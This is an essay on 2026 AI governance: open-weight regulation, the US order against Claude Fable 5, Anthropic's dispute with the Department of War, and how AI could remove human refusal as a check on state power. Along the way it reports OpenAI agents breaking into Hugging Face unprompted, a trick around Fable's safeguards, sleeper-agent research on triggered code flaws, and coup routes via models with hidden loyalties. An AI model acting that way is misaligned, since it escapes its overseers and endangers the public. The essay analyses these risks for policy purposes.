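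California's legislature put more of the burden on developers when it passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other disasters, and be able to shut their models down. Critics pointed out that no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but supporters of open weights still feared liability for what strangers did with a modified model. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it focused on the largest models whether or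 not people used them for anything risky.

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration introduced an export rule that would require companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares this to restricting access to a factory while posting its blueprints online. A company could need a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre, but not to publish them worldwide. The exemption had some logic, since export law generally doesn't cover published information and no open model was then as powerful as those the rule covered. But it would have made little sense once open models caught up. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

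Montana passed the Right to Compute Act in April 2025. It allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a similar test to censorship. The law protects someone who wants to run a downloaded model at home, but it cannot override federal export controls and does not help anyone who cannot afford the computer.

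### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

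Fable was the same underlying model as Mythos, with more safeguards, and the government apparently believed that someone had found a way around them. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, in which someone asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the trick revealed a few minor, known flaws that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and the public could not check its account against the government's evidence. Under the weapons approach, the government could suspend access before any such check and leave the company to argue for restoring it.

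Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech organisation FIRE, objected more broadly in The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap*. He called AI models expressive tools and warned that the government was claiming a "kill switch" over them, which it could use against models that embarrassed officials. He granted that the government might have had good reasons for the order, but it had not published them.

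The order is arguably harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing weights would be. Rozenshtein's case for such a ban relies on people being able to use hosted models, and this order took a hosted model away from them. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that no such order could have recalled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July.

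### A licence that courts might accept

American courts allow the state to license some expression, such as films and parades. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme may need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. If the Fable order had needed to meet these conditions, it would probably have failed at least the first and last. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

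A licensing rule that targets particular content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, while a content-neutral rule needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer might count as neutral, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a pathogen probably concerns content. Mark and Scher think even the pathogen test could meet the stricter standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods, without having to prove that an attack was imminent. The comparison is imperfect, because the charity knew whom it would be helping, whereas someone who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

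Legal writers were still divided in the autumn of 2026. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concluded that recent rulings had left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) found it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. That is sensible, because clear standards and prompt decisions would be worth having even if the courts decided that weights are not speech. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) raised the more basic question of whether a government could enforce a ban at all. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

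The federal government was moving towards licensing without these protections. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that, about three weeks after the Fable order, more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos while the public still had no access to Fable. He called this an "ad hoc licensing regime". By October the administration had a framework for AI models but had not published it, so companies that had not seen it could not prove that they met its standard. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, observed that the lack of publication left it unclear even which models the framework covered.

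### The campaign for American open weights

The July 2026 letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". It had 25 signatories at first, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face among them. The word "premature" puts the burden of proof on the government, as speech law does, but the signatories' reasons were economic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had doubts about the safety of open weights, said he was not seeking to ban them. He and the signatories therefore disagreed mainly about what evidence would justify a restriction, and when.

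Congress took up the economic argument in the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced on 1 September. The bill would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused Congress of double standards. The accusation is partly fair. A buyer has reason to care where a model comes from, because its developer might have hidden a flaw in it. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital is equally dangerous whichever country it comes from, and promoting American models does not reduce that danger.

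Neither the letter nor the bill would make anyone publish weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* comes closer to proposing a duty to supply. AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, including against rivals who train models on their outputs. The institute, a free-market think tank, proposes requiring any company that uses the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk tests. A company could avoid this duty by giving up the exemption, so the arrangement would be a bargain rather than a true obligation, and easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. The institute admits that few models may be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

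### Arguments that change with interests

A year after his essay on open source, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, because very capable AI would raise new safety concerns. His critics had said much the same in 2024. Meta's models had become more capable since the essay, which is a legitimate reason to be more cautious, but the company had also spent far more on building them and had more to lose by giving them away. It nevertheless signed the July 2026 letter.

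OpenAI and Google, which make money from hosted models, were not on the letter at first but joined within a day, ComplexDiscovery reports. Signing committed them to very little, since a company can oppose restrictions on open weights and still keep its own best weights private. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading companies do not publish even their older models, partly for fear that rivals will copy them. Support for restrictions can be just as self-interested. The legal scholar Nita Farahany relays the suspicion that some calls to regulate open weights protect profitable businesses, possibly including OpenAI, rather than the public.

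The Trump administration withdrew the Biden export rule and, in July 2025, published an action plan that encouraged open weights. Less than a year later, it used export controls to restrict Fable, a hosted model. Mowshowitz defends such changes on the grounds that more capable models need more regulation. That could explain why the administration restricted Fable after leaving weaker models alone, but not why it did so without publishing a standard.

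Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, seems to have changed his emphasis too. In Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, written after a 2024 ruling on social media, he doubted that the First Amendment would do much to stop burdensome AI regulation. After the Fable order, in a passage Zvi quotes, he called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. The two positions are compatible, since he could think such a case would be hard to win and still want someone to bring it.

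Ball also asked who outside the AI companies could sue. Customers who lost access to Fable are obvious candidates, but a First Amendment victory would protect them only from the government. They would need infrastructure law for protection against Anthropic itself.

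## Developer control as private power

The US military fought Anthropic's control of its own models harder than any other customer did. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Both sides accepted that the state should decide when to use military force, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may attach conditions to its product and what the state may do to a supplier that insists on them.

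### Two exclusions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to 200 million dollars. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. They could use it in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

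In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them.

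Amodei thought the law on surveillance was inadequate. In a statement reprinted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent this.

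On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. By that night OpenAI had agreed to supply the department's classified systems.

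Thompson observed that Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though he doubted that the law allowed a ban that broad. The government's two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

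### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its operation. Anthropic went to court in California to challenge the use of Section 3252, and to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to challenge the use of the 2018 act.

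Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had retaliated against it for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. She also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic hands over a finished model, cannot see what the department asks it, and cannot alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. Lin said the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

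In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas saw the risk in how Anthropic trains Claude before delivery. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he read "manipulate" to include training that stops a model from doing certain tasks, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop saboteurs and that the ruling made contractors choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

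The two courts could reach different results on the statutes because the wording differs, but they contradict each other on free speech. Katsas, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, and the department had still signed a contract with it. His timeline explains why the department acted in late February, but not why it chose such a severe measure over buying from someone else. Michael's memo justifying the designation supports both judges, because he objected to Anthropic's terms and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

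The evidence that Claude might fail in battle was weak. Katsas relied partly on Claude's past refusals of requests from government users. In the case Lin describes, staff at the Centers for Disease Control were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over an overseas operation, probably the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Semafor reported that an Anthropic official had discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, whose software the military used to access Claude. The executive took the discussion as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected.

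Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed to consider exceptions to their two limits if the department called them in real time to ask. This gave the department better grounds for concern, because even if Anthropic meant it as a concession, it would have given a company a say in particular operations.

In October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted a rehearing, because the full court had reversed decisions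 favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can still make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for it, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

### Who should have the last word

Writing in Stratechery, Thompson argues from power rather than law. He says that rules bind only those who can be forced to obey, which is why a country with nuclear weapons can defy international law. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, a company that controls it is building a rival to the US military, and no state will tolerate an independent power that seeks to escape its control. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

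This is plausible as a prediction, and Hobbes would have agreed with it, but what a state will tolerate does not determine what it has a right to do. Thompson also concedes that present models do not rival the military. Excluding Anthropic from the supply chain would be a strange way to deal with a rival, since the company would keep its models, staff and money while the government lost whatever influence it had as a customer. Foretek reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) that a Trump-aligned think tank has cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI against the company in court. Those warnings apply equally to OpenAI's models, which the Pentagon bought instead.

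Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion from the monopoly on force. He argues that a state must be able to defeat any private force in its territory. Frontier AI may eventually give its owner a force that no state could defeat, so he thinks the state must take some form of control over the technology before then. In Noahpinion, he imagines one company commanding a superintelligence, which would make Amodei "the Emperor of Earth", or several companies ruling as warlords. He says Anthropic can only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it.

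If Smith's forecast is right, the state will take some form of control. But "submit" could mean accepting inspections or obeying every order, and his argument requires only enough control to prevent a private army. Private companies work even on nuclear weapons. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts for them, but the government owns the weapons and decides whether to use them. Refusing to help with surveillance is also very different from trying to overthrow the state. Like Smith, Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, was making a prediction when he warned that technology companies would be nationalised if they destroyed office jobs and refused to work with the military.

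Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, appealed to democracy in a post that Stratechery quotes, arguing that voters can remove the leaders who command the armed forces but not company executives. Even a simple limit needs interpretation. If a company allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone must decide whether that covers protecting a ship during an attack or sending an aircraft carrier to a hostile coast. Luckey argues that whoever answers such questions is making military decisions.

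Luckey is right about interpretation, and the proposal that officers telephone Anthropic for exceptions shows the problem. His appeal to democracy is less convincing when Congress has passed no law on the matter, because "any lawful use" then lets the department do whatever its own lawyers think is legal. Thompson, who shares Luckey's view, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) interpreted surveillance law aggressively and creatively before Edward Snowden exposed it. Voters could hardly have approved interpretations they did not know about. Luckey also sells autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

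In an essay that Noahpinion excerpts, Dean Ball concedes to Luckey that the military probably should not accept policy limits of this kind, and that companies probably should not set them. But two administrations had accepted them, and Ball thinks the rational response to an unwise contract was to cancel it. By threatening to end Anthropic's business, he argues, the government told every company that it would take whatever it needed in the name of national security, which makes private property meaningless.

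Ball's objection is strong against Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, which Lin struck down, but weaker against public control of dangerous technology in general. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of the country's fissionable material, and it did not allow private ownership until 1964. That was a severe limit on property, but Congress imposed it by a statute that applied to everyone. Ball's complaint is mainly about officials who threaten a single company. He and Smith could both be right, because a state might need ultimate control over very powerful AI and still have acted unlawfully towards Anthropic.

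The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) that neither side was acting for the public. They say the leading models are nearly interchangeable, since users prefer the best one to the second or even the tenth only about six times out of ten. The department could therefore buy elsewhere, and Anthropic could gain more from its reputation for principle than it lost in contracts. They conclude that if the public objects to mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, Congress should restrict those activities. They also want Congress to strengthen the law that protects government suppliers from coercion.

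Their remedy is sound, but the market may not stay as competitive as it is now. User preferences are a poor measure of military value, and Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Sanders and Schneier also mention that the department had deployed dozens of open-weight models. Such models protect the state from its own suppliers, although people usually defend open weights as protection for citizens.

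### Refusing, restricting and using

A developer can refuse to sell its model, restrict what a buyer does with it, or use it for its own purposes. It would resemble a private army only if it used the model to coerce people. Thompson and Smith, however, treat Anthropic's contract terms as the beginnings of a rival military power.

A company that refuses to sell to the state deprives it of a product but gains no force of its own. The refusal matters little when another company will supply something similar the same day, as OpenAI did, but far more if one developer is well ahead of the rest.

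How much power a restriction gives the developer depends on how the developer enforces it. If the limit exists only in a contract, the army can break it in an emergency and argue about damages afterwards. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut the army off in the middle of an operation. A restriction trained into the weights also takes effect immediately, and the army might discover it only when the model refuses. Lin thought the limits on Claude Gov were only contractual, while Katsas feared that Anthropic would train them in.

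Katsas's concern is reasonable, but his remedy is broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a supply-chain risk would include a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over an unpaid bill. The government could instead require developers to disclose every restriction they train into a military model, and test the model for undisclosed ones before relying on it. The department already tests each new version of Claude, though tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions.

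A developer can also run its most capable models before anyone outside the company has them. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos before it briefed officials and gave selected partners access. A company could use such a model to break into networks or manipulate markets, and some writers fear that a small group could use one to seize power. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that the capacity for this kind of harm already exists. A ban on selling to the Pentagon does not stop a developer from using its own models in these ways.

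The East India Company is the classic case of a company that used force itself. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia, and it later raised its own army. After defeating the ruler of Bengal in 1757, it obtained the right to collect the province's taxes, which helped pay for further conquests. Parliament took its first serious steps to supervise the company in 1773, when the company needed a government loan, but did not end its rule until 1858, after a huge rebellion in India. An AI developer today has no soldiers, territory or power to tax, so the case is more useful as a warning about how late a government can act. Britain let a profitable company govern millions of people for about a century before taking over.

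Private military contractors use force too, but a state hires and authorises them. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, which protected American diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in a Baghdad square, by the Iraqi government's count. The State Department renewed Blackwater's contract the following spring because it had few other ways to protect its staff. A US court later convicted four guards, and Trump pardoned them in 2020. A developer would closely resemble such a contractor if it ran AI agents for an army and directed their work. Anthropic only supplied Claude Gov and could not see the department's requests.

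A reader commenting on Smith's essay raised a better comparison: Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea so its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying later that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He used no force, but his decision took effect at once because his company ran the network, and Ukraine had no real substitute. In this respect he had more power over Ukraine's operation than Anthropic had over any American one. The Pentagon later signed its own contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave a government more say over the terms.

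### A check that nobody elected

Anthropic's best defence is that the law on surveillance is out of date. Legislators wrote much of it when following thousands of people required thousands of officers, so the cost protected people whom the law did not. Thompson accepts this point and calls AI a "friction solvent", but he thinks the answer is new laws and stronger oversight. He thinks relying on an unelected executive would lead to something more despotic. Congress may take years to pass such laws, and the department could build the surveillance system in the meantime.

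After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked American telephone companies for their customers' call records. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused because it doubted the request was legal, while larger companies had cooperated. The refusal protected Qwest's customers but did not stop the programme. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed its extent. This precedent suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check when others will do the work, and little threat to the state for the same reason. An indispensable company can stop a programme by refusing, but it then decides the matter for everybody.

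A refusal is easier to justify as a check if the company announces the limit before any operation, gives reasons that others can examine, and lets the buyer go elsewhere. It should also give way if Congress, after open debate, authorises the activity. The company could then still decline to take part in something it thought wrong, as a conscientious objector might, but it could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law.

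Anthropic's conduct mostly meets these conditions. Both limits had been in its military contracts from the start, Amodei explained them in public, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Granting exceptions by telephone would not meet the conditions, because an official would be deciding at short notice and in secret, with the kind of discretion that Luckey objects to.

The conditions also allow refusals that Anthropic's supporters might dislike. Another developer could refuse to let the government use its model to investigate tax evasion or enforce civil rights law, arguing that AI had made enforcement too powerful. Defending a developer's right to refuse means accepting that some developers will use that right badly.

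The people best placed to check a developer are often inside it. Employees can leave or speak out, and some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic also has a trust that can choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members own no shares in the company. But the public does not choose the employees or trustees, who don't have to consult it. Customers can leave if they have somewhere to go, but a person the government uses Claude to watch is not a customer. Courts can enforce a contract or punish a crime, but usually after the harm is done. To check a developer before it does harm, someone outside the company needs the right to inspect it and the power to make it stop.

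### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's decision, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and assign responsibility to a board committee. The accord leaves much to the companies, as reflected in the title of the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

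The accord is most useful against a developer's misuse of its own system. An auditor with access to internal records might notice agents running without authorisation, or executives secretly using an unreleased model. But the company hires the auditor, and paid auditors do not always tell companies what they need to hear. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had earned large consulting fees from Enron, whose books it approved before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect and fine auditors. The accord has no comparable body with legal powers.

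The accord also does not resolve the quarrel with the Department of War. Internal controls do not determine whether a supplier may forbid its customer to surveil Americans, and "any lawful use" remains the department's policy. The accord may even make the quarrel harder to settle fairly, because a developer that needs the administration's goodwill for a favourable review has a reason to drop a restriction that officials dislike, even if no official asks it to.

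In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An intelligence chief can examine secret capabilities that an ordinary regulator cannot. But the agencies he coordinates would benefit from the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support, so he is poorly placed to judge such a refusal. Because the administration has not published its framework for approving models, developers have no clear standard to cite if they dispute his decisions. Congress could assign inspection to an agency that does not buy or use the models for surveillance, and write rules for military use that bind both the department and its suppliers.

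## What changes when enforcement no longer needs people

Every government so far has needed people to carry out its threats. Soldiers have to march, police have to make arrests and clerks have to keep the records, and any of them may refuse. Hobbes and Madison disagreed widely about how much force the state should have, but both assumed that force would be made up of people. Hobbes wrote in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil wars, that the power of the mighty has no foundation except the opinion and belief of the people. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, a ruler would no longer have to win them over.

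### Why rulers depend on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He argued that because force is always on the side of the governed, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's belief that the government benefits them, has a right to rule, and upholds property rights.

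Hume argued that reward and fear cannot by themselves explain why people obey a ruler. Nobody expects rewards from a man who has no authority yet, and a tyrant acting alone can physically hurt very few people. The rest of his power comes from what each subject believes, or from what each thinks the others believe. A whole country may therefore obey a man it hates because everyone expects everyone else to obey.

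The argument also covers despots. Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamalukes (slave soldiers) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". This check does not always favour the public. In AD 193 the praetorian guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne.

On 9 October 1989, at least 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. It had openly threatened to use firearms and had 8,000 security personnel waiting, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. The marchers had reason to take the threat seriously, because Chinese troops had killed protesters in Beijing that June and Egon Krenz, a senior East German leader, had praised the crackdown (BBC, *East Germany 1989*). According to the museum, the Leipzig police chief suggested a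 retreat, and Erich Honecker, the party leader in Berlin, was unavailable. The forces withdrew without firing. Honecker resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall fell within a month after that.

In Leipzig, local officials backed down before anyone had to disobey an order to shoot, in large part because of the size of the crowd. But the government's threat still depended on people who had to look at that crowd and decide whether to fire. That check had failed in Beijing. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters, so the government imprisoned him and sent them in under other officers. Refusal protects people only if enough armed people refuse at about the same time.

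### How AI could remove the check

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways a government depends on its police, intelligence services and army. The government cannot antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. AI weakens both restraints by taking over these forces' work, and it could help a government predict unrest and stop it before it starts.

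A government could overcome widespread refusal by its police long before AI replaced every officer. Suppose a president wants to arrest the leaders of the opposition, and needs 20,000 police to find them, guard the streets and hold back protesters. If only one officer in ten would take part, a force of 100,000 supplies 10,000, and the plan fails. If software does the searching and drones guard the streets, the plan might need only 5,000 officers, and would then succeed even though nine in ten would still refuse.

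Officials who do desk work can also refuse orders. In 1972 John Dean, counsel to President Richard Nixon, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people connected with the rival presidential campaign and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury Secretary, then put the list in a safe and did not investigate. An automated audit system that accepted instructions from the White House could have opened all the cases the same day.

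The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Rozenshtein have discussed how AI could centralise power across government agencies and leave less room for human deliberation. Courts may find the results hard to review. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that the rules on delegating decisions and giving reasons for them are still written for human officials.

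A government could automate enforcement without planning a tyranny. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because they compete with other states, because automation lowers costs, and because automated systems don't take bribes or build a power base of their own. Citizens might at first get less crime and better services. Automation would also prevent some bad uses of discretion, like that of the Southern sheriffs who declined to stop lynchings.

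Kulveit and colleagues also fear that a state will care less about its citizens once it no longer depends on their taxes. They compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their people and buy the army's loyalty. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions that already work may survive losing the incentive that helped create them.

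All of this is a forecast. No army could dismiss its soldiers today, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable. An automated force would still need engineers, electricity and spare parts, so some people could refuse to help. But there would be far fewer of them, and a ruler could choose them carefully and pay them well. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

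### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of a faster danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup has always needed supporters, but they argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power without them. They describe three ways this could happen.

In the first, a head of state or military commander openly replaces staff with AI loyal to him personally. He already has lawful authority over the institution, so each replacement may look like an ordinary purchase.

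In the second case, the loyalty is hidden. Someone at an AI company trains a model to secretly serve him, the model passes its security tests, and the army installs it in robots that later carry out a coup. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. They trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than planning a coup, but an inspector would have the same trouble detecting either behaviour.

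The third route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government keep control of a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or breaking into networks, and use it to gather power until they can take over. An AI developer taking this route might not need soldiers, unlike the East India Company, which faced a rebellion in 1857 that began among its Indian troops.

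Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies for each of these routes to a coup. They say developers should write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several stakeholders. They also say governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

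Using several AI suppliers works best against a hidden loyalty, since a conspirator at one company would control only part of the army. It does little against a president who openly orders every supplier to make its model obey him. Sharing access could give courts and the legislature AI as good as the executive's, but each additional institution with access might misuse the system or let it leak.

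The plotter also has to trust the machines. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI makes it very easy for the AI to take that power, because he has few people to help control it. The worry is reasonable, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it gives everyone else no reason to feel safer.

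### Strong states and small arms

The case for concentrating force in the state is weaker if the state's agents cannot refuse orders. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes let subjects refuse a dangerous or dishonourable command unless their refusal would defeat the purpose for which they had set up the sovereign. A sovereign with automated forces would not have to worry about how many would refuse. He could also keep control of a territory where almost nobody thought his rule legitimate. By Weber's definition, he would not have a monopoly on *legitimate* force, but the people living under him could do little about it.

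Private arms also become less useful. Madison counted on a limit to how many soldiers a country could support, but the size of a drone force depends on factories and money. Rifles deter soldiers who are afraid of dying, but a government can buy another drone when it loses one. Peaceful protest also becomes less effective because machines that only follow orders cannot defect, and Stephan and Chenoweth found that large-scale defections greatly improved a campaign's chances.

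Rifles would still have some uses. In 2013 someone with a rifle disabled 17 transformers at an electricity substation in California, and an automated army needs electricity. But the same attack could also cut power to a hospital, and it is hard to see how scattered sabotage would replace a government with a better one. For a republican, who commands and trains the machines becomes more important than how many citizens own guns.

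### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If people are no longer there to refuse unlawful orders, one answer is to train the AI to refuse them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its principal, the person or body it acts for, only within those laws. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that, if they staffed a government, they might obey its unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would.

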